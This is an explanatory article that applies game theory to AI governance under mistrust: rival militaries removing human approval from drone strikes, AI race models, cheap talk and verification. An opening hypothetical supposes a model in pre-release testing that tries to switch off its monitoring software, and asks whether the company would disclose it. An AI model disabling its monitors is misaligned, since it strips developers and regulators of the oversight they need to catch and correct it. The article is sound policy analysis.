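# Governing high-stakes AI when the parties do not trust each other

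## What does it mean to govern AI under mutual mistrust?

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, company rules and institutions people use to try to control what AI developers build and how others use it. It is hardest when several parties would all have to hold back, none can see what the others are doing, and each has reason to doubt what the others say.

Suppose two rival militaries own armed drones whose software can find and attack targets. For now, a person approves each strike. Either side could remove that step, and its drones would then react faster than the enemy's. Each would prefer that neither did, because software that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier could kill dozens of people or set off a battle that no commander ordered. But neither side can tell from the outside whether the other's drones still wait for approval.

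Suppose an AI company is testing a new model before release, and its engineers find that the model sometimes tries to switch off the software that monitors it. The regulator cannot see these tests. If the company reports the finding, it may face a delay, an inquiry and bad publicity. If it stays silent, it may fix the fault quietly, or it may release a product that nobody outside the company knows is dangerous. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that a company in the United States may have no clear obligation to publicly disclose alarming behaviour found in testing if there is no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or industry reporting rule.

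### Basic terms

Both situations involve high-stakes deployment, which means using an AI system where a failure could cost many lives, start or widen a war, or cause irreversible harm. Caution means holding the system back until its owners have tested it and people have it under control. Early deployment means using it before adequate testing or with reduced human control. For example, a military deploys early if its drone no longer waits for approval, even after years of testing, and a company does so if it uses a model that its staff have barely tested, even if they supervise it closely.

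Human control is a person's real ability to understand, approve and stop what a system does. An officer who has two seconds to approve a target and cannot check why the software picked it has very little control. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that given the limits of AI at the time, people and machines together would make better decisions than either alone, but that machines are faster. Militaries have good reasons to keep people involved, because they want weapons they can trust and effective command of their forces. But they may automate anyway if they expect to face a faster enemy.

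Private information means facts that one party knows and the other cannot observe, such as test results, capabilities or intentions. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives an example from 1904. Russia's leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better spies, and it knew how much its army had improved. Sharing what it knew might have won concessions from Russia without a war. But the Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

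Secrets alone need not prevent an agreement. Powell (2006), writing on the same bargaining problem, adds that the party holding the information must also have an incentive to misrepresent it. The company with the misbehaving model has that incentive, because it would like the regulator to think the model is safe whether or not it is. Verification is any process by which one party gains evidence that another keeps a rule. Inspections, sensors and outside audits can each provide such evidence, though it may fall well short of proof.

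### The four payoffs

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe such situations compactly. Each of two parties either is cautious or deploys early. This gives four possible outcomes, and each outcome has a payoff for each party, a number for how good it is for that party.

| | The other side is cautious | The other side deploys early |
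|---|---|---|
| **One's own side is cautious** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **One's own side deploys early** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

For the drone forces, R is each military's payoff when both require human approval for strikes. If only one drops that step, it has the faster drones and gets T, while the one still waiting for approval gets S. P is what each gets when both have dropped it. All four payoffs leave out the losses in money, time, sales or military effect that come from being cautious, which must be subtracted separately.

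Military planners made such comparisons before game theory existed. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), an article on why states that want only safety can still threaten one another, reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer compared what would follow if only Britain built a line (T), if only Russia did (S), and if both did (P). He never mentioned the case where neither built (R), and without it the railway was bound to look attractive.

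An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. It may be bad for both parties, and a situation may have more than one equilibrium.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example with two equilibria. They argue against a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria, although each state gets ten times as much from mutual restraint. The sizes of the numbers are arbitrary, and Katzke and Futerman say their argument would hold even if the states preferred restraint only mildly.

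### Opposed interests, mistrust and promises that do not bind

When rivals both deploy AI early instead of holding back, the cause may be opposed interests, mistrust or the lack of any way to make a promise binding. An observer who sees only the result cannot tell which of these caused it.

Interests are opposed when at least one party does not want the bargain. That party would rather have both sides deploy early than both hold back (P > R), and no reassurance about the rival will change its mind. Game theorists call it deadlock when both parties have this preference and the payoffs run T > P > R > S. In a full deadlock, the conflict is mainly between the two parties and anyone else who would suffer from a failure.

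*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this form. In each round the players choose safe or unsafe development, with T at 2.4, P at 2, R at 1 and S at 0.6. Two players who always choose unsafe development earn more than two who always choose safe development, unless they lose everything, a risk that builds up over the race. If that risk can rise above about 13 percent, two safe players can expect more in total than two unsafe ones, even though the unsafe choice has the higher payoff in every round. Whether a party has any interest in a mutual halt can therefore depend on how large it thinks the risk is.

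Fearon thinks that scholars assume deadlock between states too readily. War harms both sides, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. This reasoning applies only partly to AI, because early deployment may bring both parties profit or military strength for years before anything fails, and a party that expects no failure sees no loss that a bargain would prevent.

Mistrust is a low estimate of the probability that the other side will be cautious or tell the truth. It can prevent caution even when the parties' interests agree completely. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's story of hunters surrounding a stag. Each hunter's first choice is for everyone to stay at his post, because then they will all eat well (R). His second is to catch a rabbit while the others wait (T), his third is for everyone to chase rabbits (P), and his last is to stay after someone else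 has left (S). This order, R > T > P > S, is that of an assurance game. A hunter who is sure that the rest will stay gains nothing by leaving. But one of them may have misunderstood the plan, be unable to resist a rabbit, or doubt another hunter, and anyone who voices such a worry gives the others a new reason to leave.

The payoffs matter as well as the doubts. Jervis observes that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today may go after the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. In his view, the fear of being exploited, that is, of a very bad S, does most to stop states from cooperating. A party's trust threshold, meaning how sure it must be of the other before its own caution is worthwhile, depends on all four payoffs.

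The political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted in E-IR's *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, defines mistrust as the belief that the other side "prefers to exploit one's cooperation". Fearon doubts that two states would ever fail at a stag hunt, because they could simply talk to each other. He is right if each knows that the other would rather cooperate than exploit its cooperation, but rival militaries usually do not know that. A government that would gladly exploit its rival's restraint has every reason to present itself as cautious, so its assurances are weak evidence of its intentions.

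A third kind of failure can occur even between parties who know everything about each other. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather leave the other alone than face him in a gunfight. Their payoffs run T > R > P > S, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Both men prefer peace to a gunfight, and all they lack is a way to make a binding promise. Better information would not help, because each already knows that the other would gain from treachery. They need a sheriff to enforce an agreement. Playing the game repeatedly often makes cooperation possible, but it does not help here, because a man who loses the first round cannot play again.

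Fearon also works out when the lack of an outside enforcer matters between states. Let *f* be state A's chance of winning a war if it strikes first and *g* its chance if it strikes second, and let each side's cost of war be measured as a share of what is in dispute. State A will keep the peace only if its peacetime share is at least *f* minus its own cost, and state B only if A's share is at most *g* plus B's cost. Both conditions can hold only when *f* − *g* is no greater than the two costs combined. Suppose that striking first raises A's chance from 40 to 70 percent, and that war would cost the two sides a combined 20 percent of the stakes. Then no division of the stakes keeps the peace by itself, although some divisions would be better for both sides than war.

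Drones that win by reacting first could widen the gap between *f* and *g*. Fearon is cautious about how often such an advantage causes a war on its own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he does not find that they thought attacking was best regardless of what diplomacy achieved. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other problems worse by leaving fewer agreements that would hold.

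These problems need different remedies. Verification directly addresses mistrust. When promises are not binding, it helps only if someone can punish a violation or if the evidence arrives early enough for the other side to respond. It does not help when a party never wanted the agreement, because that party needs payment or a different view of what it stands to lose.

The two sides of a dispute may also face different obstacles. In the unreviewed preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In their Trust world, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing alone. In the Preemption world, a race is the only equilibrium. In the Subversion world, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance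 to overtake. Reassurance could be enough for a mutual pause in the Trust world, but it would not stop the trailing state in the Subversion world. Which world the states are in depends on the gap between them, the prize for winning and, above all, how bad they think a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues assume, based on surveys of researchers, that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

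Games with two choices and four payoffs leave out much, including half-measures, third parties and the order in which the sides act. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. These games are safer for telling the obstacles apart than for predicting what any government will do.

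### Rival states, and companies under a regulator

Rival states are peers, and no higher authority can enforce their promises to each other. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind even themselves, let alone their successors, because minds change and new people come to power. In the drone case, mistrust and the inability to make binding commitments can therefore occur together, since each military doubts what the other intends now and knows that the intention may not last. The situation is also symmetrical because both sides make the same choice, both have secrets, and neither can order the other to open its software to inspection.

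A regulator has legal power over companies, so it can sometimes solve a problem that competitors cannot solve among themselves. Scharre gives the example of the stock market, where automated high-speed trading contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a price moves too fast, so no trader had to trust another to stop. Similarly, if an AI regulator could hold back every company at once, no company would have to fear being the only cautious one.

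That power is of little use without facts, and the company has most of them. According to CNA, no US federal law specifically covers developers of highly capable AI. General rules cover some events. A publicly traded company, for instance, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. California requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess certain grave risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Those assessments still begin with what the company knows about its own systems.

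The company has its own reasons to distrust the government. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue a firm that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. If an AI system did something criminal, the Justice Department could argue that its maker had recklessly allowed it. These powers make lying riskier, but they may also make a company fear that an honest report will be used as evidence against it. A regulator could promise leniency in return for candour, but another agency, or the regulator's next head, might not honour the promise. The commitment problem can therefore arise even in a working legal system, because the government cannot bind itself.

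The payoff letters must be adjusted here because the company and the regulator choose between different actions. The company decides whether to report the fault and delay the release, and the regulator decides what to do with the report. Each party needs its own set of payoffs, and what the company expects to lose by reporting depends largely on how it thinks the regulator will respond.

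## Why would two sides that both prefer caution still deploy early?

Two militaries can both want a person to approve every drone strike and still both remove that person, because each has to choose before it knows what the other has chosen. In an assurance game (R > T > P > S), each side does best by matching the other. Its decision depends on how likely it thinks the other side is to be cautious, and on how much it could lose by being cautious itself.

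### The trust threshold

Let *p* be one side's estimate of the probability that the other will be cautious, and let *c* be its own cost of caution. If it is cautious, it can expect *p*R + (1 − *p*)S − *c*, because it pays the cost whatever the other side does. If it deploys early, it can expect *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. Caution pays when

*p*(R − T) ≥ (1 − *p*)(P − S) + *c*

R − T is the gain from mutual caution, and it counts only in so far as the other side is likely to be cautious. P − S is the loss from being cautious alone, and it counts in so far as the other side is likely to deploy early. Solving for *p* gives the trust threshold:

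*p\** = (P − S + *c*) / (R − T + P − S)

If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0 for both militaries, the threshold is (2 + *c*) / 3.

| Cost of caution (*c*) | Trust threshold (*p\**) | Kind of situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | Assurance game |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | Assurance game |
| 1 | 1 | Borderline |
| Between 1 and 2 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 2 | None | Deadlock |

Even when caution carries no penalty (*c* = 0), a military will choose it only if it thinks the other side is at least two-thirds likely to be cautious. If it has no idea what the other side will do and puts the chance at 50 percent, it deploys early, even though it likes mutual caution best. The required likelihood rises to 83 percent at *c* = 0.5 and 100 percent at *c* = 1, where even certainty makes caution only as good as early deployment.

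When *c* is between 1 and 2, R − *c* is less than T, so each side does better by deploying early whatever the other does. But R − *c* is still more than P, so both militaries would prefer mutual caution to both deploying early. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it. When *c* is above 2, R − *c* is less than P, and the situation becomes a deadlock. Rising costs can therefore change the problem even if neither side's opinion of the other changes.

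Below *c* = 1, the higher the cost of caution, the more confident each military must be that the other will be cautious too. A military that thinks the other is 80 percent likely to be cautious can bear a cost of 0.4. If its estimate falls to 70 percent, it can bear only 0.1. High costs also give each side reason to doubt the other. If each military knows that its rival is short of people to approve strikes, each has a reason to expect the rival to stop requiring human approval, which makes its own caution harder to justify.

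The same reasoning applies to two AI companies that would both rather finish testing their models before release. For each company, *c* is what it gives up by waiting, such as several months of sales. The more investors press a company to release, the surer it must be that its competitor is also waiting in order to hold off.

### The security dilemma

Either military can lose the other's trust just by trying to defend itself. Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that if Germany's fleet became superior to Britain's, the German army could conquer Britain. He saw no equivalent danger to Germany, because a British naval victory would bring Britain no closer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct,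 because the German navy was a weapon against Britain, but German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

Misreading the other side's motives makes this worse. A government that considers its own peaceful aims obvious will assume that only an aggressor could object to its weapons. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who said at a 1949 Senate hearing that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. Acheson recommended the biblical saying about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them to any nation that felt threatened by the treaty. On this view, Soviet objections could only be evidence of guilt. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) cites Grey's later account of the years before 1914, in which each side took the other's arms purchases as hostile acts and an intensifying arms race followed.

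Mistaking an aggressor for a state with limited aims can be just as dangerous. Jervis argues that British leaders, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, treated Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy might have suited a Germany content with its position, but it helped bring about a war that devastated Europe.

Game theorists have since shown that mistrust can prevent cooperation even when nobody misreads anything. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd (2007) examined how states that want only security deal with states that may not share that aim. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give example payoffs for one of his models. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other, 0 from mutual competition and −1 from being exploited. A hostile state gets 2 from exploitation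 and only 1 from mutual cooperation. Each state knows its own type, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the other being benign. In a single round with these payoffs, a benign state's threshold for cooperating is 50 percent trust. Two benign states that each put the probability at 40 percent will therefore compete without either making an error in reasoning.

Kydd nevertheless doubts that mistrust between states is usually misplaced. He argues that most of the mistrust in the early Cold War was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. An arms race is therefore weak evidence that both sides wanted to avoid one. He also argues that two trustworthy states can reassure each other by taking risks that a hostile state would avoid, an idea he had developed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000).

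Yoder and Haynes tested this more hopeful claim by having volunteers play the game in a laboratory. In Kydd's model, two benign players can build trust however little they start with, if the first stakes are the right size. The volunteers responded to stakes in the direction he predicted, but they cooperated much less often than his model implies, and those who started with less trust found cooperation considerably harder. Laboratory volunteers are a poor substitute for governments, but the result is reason to doubt that two well-meaning parties will always end up acting cautiously.

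### How doubt spreads

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found that an arms race can be inevitable even if each side is almost sure that the other would prefer restraint. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's.

The drone case has the same structure if each military knows only its own cost of caution, *c*. Suppose *c* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.1, independently for each side, and keep the other payoffs as before. There is a 9 percent chance that a military's cost is above 1, in which case it will deploy early whatever it expects the other side to do. In the remaining 91 percent of cases, it likes mutual caution best.

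Each military knows that committed types are never cautious, so it can be at most 91 percent sure that the other will be cautious. At that level, caution is the better choice only for types with a cost of up to 3 × 0.91 − 2 = 0.73. A military with a cost of 0.8 would be cautious if it were sure the other would be too, but since it can't be sure, it deploys early to protect itself.

The other side can work this out too, so it knows that only types up to 0.73, or 66 percent of the range, might be cautious. But even a military of type 0 needs at least a 67 percent chance that the other side will be cautious before it will be cautious itself. No type remains cautious, and both militaries deploy early with certainty, although the chance that both would have preferred mutual caution was about 83 percent.

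Making committed types rarer adds steps to this collapse but does not prevent it. If costs run from 0 to 1.01, only 1 percent of types are committed, and the share that might still be cautious falls from 99 percent to 96, 87, 61, and then zero. Officials who stopped reasoning after a step or two would keep some of the caution, so it matters how far ahead each side expects the other to think.

The result requires that the two sides' costs be independent and that every type prefer to deploy early if certain that the other side will. There must also be enough types close to being committed, which Baliga and Sjöström express as a multiplier condition. Let *a* be a government's cost of arming, *d* its loss if only the other side arms, and F(*a*) the share of types whose cost of arming is *a* or less. The condition is that F(*a*) × *d* is at least *a* for every possible value of *a*. If it holds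 and some types are committed, however few, an arms race is the only equilibrium. In the drone example, *a* is 1.1 − *c* and *d* is 3.1, so F(*a*) × *d* is about 2.8 times *a*, and the condition holds easily.

Doubt does not spread when few types lie between the committed ones and the rest. If 9 percent of militaries are committed and all the others have a cost of 0.5, the others need an 83 percent chance that their rival will be cautious. They have a 91 percent chance, so they can all remain cautious. Baliga and Sjöström note that this is why doubt does not spread in Kydd's models, which contain only two kinds of state. If hostile states are rare enough, the benign ones have no reason to arm. In the drone example, doubt spreads to everyone else through the militaries in the middle, which would be cautious if they were a little surer of their rival.

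The doubt must also be mutual to rule out caution by both sides in this example. If everyone knew that one military's cost was 0.5, the other could count on its caution and would match it unless its own cost was above 1. The first military would then see a 91 percent chance that the other would be cautious, more than the 83 percent it needs to be cautious itself.

Baliga and Sjöström read Jervis as attributing arms spirals partly to leaders who fail to understand them. But in their own model, both governments understand the situation perfectly, and they arm because each knows that the other understands it too.

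### What talk can achieve

The militaries cannot reassure each other just by stating their intentions. A military has a reason to promise caution whether or not it plans to be cautious, so the promise gives the other side no information. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that they have no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can check them.

A scheme in which the more aggressive types admit that they are aggressive does not work either. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if all types more inclined to arm than some cut-off announce aggression and the others announce restraint, an arms race is certain, whatever anyone announces. If announcing restraint made the other side any more likely to hold back, the aggressive types would lie and announce it too.

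But Baliga and Sjöström's second main result is that talk can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero when committed types are rare enough. This depends on a strange pattern of messages. In the drone example, militaries that lose little by being cautious announce "Dove", those that lose quite a lot announce "Hawk", and those that lose the most also announce "Dove". If both announce "Hawk", both are cautious. If the messages differ, both deploy early. If both announce "Dove", the militaries that lose little are cautious and those that lose the most deploy early.

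A military with a fairly high cost would be cautious if it were sure the other side would be too, but the risk of being wrong is too great. It announces "Hawk" to make sure that both sides act alike. It can trust a rival that also announces "Hawk", because a military committed to deploying early would rather announce "Dove" and take advantage of a cautious rival. Low-cost militaries announce "Dove" because announcing "Hawk" would more often lead both sides to deploy early, and they accept that a few of the others announcing "Dove" are lying.

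When costs range from 0 to 1.01 and 1 percent of types are committed, Baliga and Sjöström's equations place 79 percent of types in the low-cost group, 16 percent in the middle group and 5 percent in the high-cost group. Mutual caution then occurs about 65 percent of the time, but never occurs when the militaries cannot talk. In about 8 percent of cases, one military misplaces its trust and is cautious alone. The equations have no solution once committed types exceed about 2 percent, so this pattern of talk could not produce mutual caution in the earlier example, where 9 percent of types were committed.

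It is also only one possible equilibrium. In another, both sides ignore whatever the other tells them. In a third, they send the same messages but both show restraint only about half the time, even when committed types are extremely rare. Yoder and Haynes mention a 2013 model, also limited to cheap talk, that Acharya and Ramsay offered in support of the pessimistic view that states must assume the worst of one another. And if the payoffs put both sides in a prisoner's dilemma, talk is useless, because each would deploy early even if it believed the other.

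Baliga and Sjöström use naval history to illustrate the messages. Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany suspend warship building for 1913, and Britain would have armed only if Germany seemed unwilling to do the same. Germany took a hawkish line, and an arms race followed. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord limiting his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, which he did not intend to respect. Britain could hardly have distinguished his government from one that meant to keep the accord.

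### Timing, catching up and half-measures

These calculations assume that the two sides choose simultaneously. In practice one may move months before the other, but the order matters only if the later side can see what the earlier one did. In the example with costs up to 1.1, if one military chooses first and its choice is visible and irreversible, the chance of mutual caution rises from zero to 91 percent. If the first military deploys early, the other will follow, and the first gets 2. If the first is cautious, the other will match it with a probability of 91 percent, so the first can expect 3.64 − *c*. That is more than 2 at every possible cost, so even a committed early deployer would be cautious if it had to go first.

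Drone software makes a visible and lasting choice difficult, because an update could remove the approval step overnight without the rival noticing. A warship, by contrast, takes years to build in a dockyard that others can watch.

The ability to catch up later can protect a cautious side much as seeing the other side's move first does. Jervis points out that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents and advocates disagreed about the size of P − S. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

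A cautious military might notice the other's early deployment and catch up after a quarter of the period that the payoffs cover. The early deployer would then get T for that quarter and P afterwards, an average of 2.25. The cautious side would get S and then P, an average of 1.5, minus a quarter of its *c*. For a military with *c* = 0.5, the trust threshold for starting out cautious would fall from 0.83 to 0.33. No type in the example would still be committed to starting early, because even with *c* = 1.1 mutual caution brings 2.9, more than the 2.25 from deploying early.

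Waiting and catching up later works only if a short lead brings a small advantage. If drones that react first can destroy the other side's drones on the first day, the slower side has no time to catch up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists taking turns to move and an advantage for the side that moves second among the factors that could change the results of its model of two competing countries.

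Caution also comes in degrees. A military can require approval for attacks on people but let its drones shoot down incoming missiles without it, and a company can release a model to a hundred customers before offering it to everyone. Jervis recommends breaking a large exchange into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its part and loses little if it has not. This helps because each side can use what it learns to revise *p* before the next step. Smaller stakes do not lower the trust threshold by themselves, since dividing the cost and all four payoffs by ten leaves *p\** unchanged.

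Half-measures are hard to judge. If a military cuts an officer's time to check a target from two minutes to ten seconds, a person still checks it. The military may consider itself cautious, while its rival sees early deployment and deploys early too.

The assumption that costs are independent is more doubtful for companies than for states. Two AI companies may depend on the same investors and chip suppliers, so a boom could raise the cost of caution for both at once. Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold under such shared pressures as long as enough private differences remain. They are more concerned about their assumption that each nation is a single actor with one set of preferences. A faction that wants an arms race could deliberately provoke the other side, and its own government's sincere promises would then do less to reassure that side.

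### What a remedy can change

Under the threshold formula, a remedy could change any of four quantities. A military with *c* = 0.5 that sees an 80 percent chance that the other side will be cautious falls just short of its 83 percent threshold. Any one of the changes in this table would make caution worthwhile for it.

| Quantity | Now | Needed | Examples of how to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of caution (*c*) | 0.5 | 0.4 | Faster testing, more trained staff |
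| Loss from being cautious alone (P − S) | 2 | 1.5 | Better defences, a quick way to catch up |
| Gain from mutual caution (R − T) | 1 | 1.125 | Shared benefits, penalties for deploying early |
| Probability of the other's caution (*p*) | 0.80 | 0.83 | Evidence of what the other side is doing |

Of the payoffs, the cost of testing needs the smallest change because a cautious side bears it whatever the other side does. It suffers the loss from being cautious alone only if the other side deploys early, which this military thinks has a 20 percent chance. That loss matters more to a more suspicious military. The units are arbitrary, though, so reducing the cost of testing by 0.1 may be far more expensive than reducing the loss by 0.5.

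The changes also differ in how well they stop doubt from spreading. In the example with costs up to 1.1, cutting P − S from 2 to 0.5 only slows the collapse. The share of types that might be cautious still falls from 91 percent to 79, 62, 39, 7 and then zero. Bringing the highest possible cost below 1, or raising R − T above 1.1, removes the committed types that start the collapse, so mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. Mutual early deployment remains an equilibrium too, because a military that expects the other to deploy early still does better by deploying early itself. Even with favourable payoffs, each side therefore needs some reason to believe that the other will be cautious.

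## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

If each side needs a reason to believe that the other will be cautious, learning more about each other could help, but that depends on what they learn. A military could learn how good its rival's drones are, which is information about capability, or whether a person still approves their strikes, which is information about conduct. The best-known models of technology races deal with information about capability, and in several of them the parties are safer with less of it.

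In these models, each party divides its effort between safety and performance instead of making an either-or choice between caution and early deployment. Performance helps a party finish first. The winner deploys its system, and the winner's level of safety determines the risk of a disaster that harms everyone.

### When the best score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between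 them. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that one leads by a gap of Δ. The team behind can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. It will try this if a win at that lower level is worth more to it than a safer win by the leader. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety level, *s*, until the other team no longer gains by overtaking. This happens at *s* = Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At maximum enmity, a gap of 0.4 leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster, and a gap of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent risk.

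If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk. But a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too, which limits the damage. If the teams do not know even their own capability, they all choose the same level of safety. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
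|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first two rows, risk rises with each piece of knowledge, which is the paper's main finding. Armstrong and colleagues also point out the exception in the third row. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot compared with ability (a low µ), teams that know both capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Complete ignorance is never the worst case, but a developer usually has some idea of its own ability, so the practical choice is mostly between the last two columns.

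More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row rise to 60, 67 and 67 percent. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because a larger field then makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

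### When luck matters

In a real race, the better team sometimes loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the earlier model but lets luck affect the result. A state that leads in performance wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a lead turns into victory. At *m* = 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at *m* = 1, 73 percent at *m* = 10 and more than 99 percent at *m* = 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

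Learning about a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the two states discover. If they are close, each has reason to cut back on safety to get ahead. A wide gap weakens that incentive, because the weaker state sees little point in taking risks to catch up and the stronger one has little to fear.

Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. The payoffs imply that two evenly matched states that know they are even will each choose a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*), capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, both choose full safety as long as *m* is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.44 at *m* = 5 and 0.22 at *m* = 10. A close race is therefore dangerous only if a small cut in safety substantially improves a state's chance of winning.

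States that cannot see each other's capabilities respond less to changes in decisiveness. Much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they fear being behind, and they keep gambling even when luck matters somewhat more. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing both states' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, after which secrecy is safer. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of victory.

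The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the slightest lead decides the race, which makes a close race as dangerous as possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when a race is highly decisive and enmity is high. Both papers also agree that states would be at least as safe if they did not know their own capability.

In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information might have prevented this race. But even after learning the truth, the United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance can explain only how the race began.

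Learning about a rival's progress can also speed up a race, as the space race illustrates. President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then failed to launch a satellite in December and succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were. These few cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they cannot test it.

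Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Openness about capability may therefore be safest early in a race and most dangerous near the end, when governments most want to know how their rivals are doing.

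In the drone case, the loser of the race may also deploy its drones. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk grows as it depends more on the loser's safety. The loser is often the weaker and more reckless side, and each state has less reason to invest in safety when the other's carelessness can cause a disaster anyway.

### When the side behind stops waiting

Unlike these models, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, lets a state make its system safer by waiting until it understands the technology better. Two states learn about a technology over time, and each can see how much the other knows. In every period, a state may deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk of disaster.

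A simplified example shows why a laggard might not wait. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and losing later. Let the harm from a disaster be 1 and the harm from defeat be *e*, the laggard's enmity. The expected harm is *e* if it waits and 0.1 + 0.6*e* if it deploys, so deploying is better whenever *e* is above 0.25. If the chance of winning were only 1 percent and the chance of disaster still 10 percent, deploying would be better only when *e* is above about 0.91.

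The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that is hostile and close enough to have a real chance. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful system more safely, so the shared risk falls. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that catching up raises the risk when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, because the laggard would otherwise hold back. Learning that a rival is well ahead can thus lead one government to hold back and another to take more risks. The 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also links being behind to taking risks.

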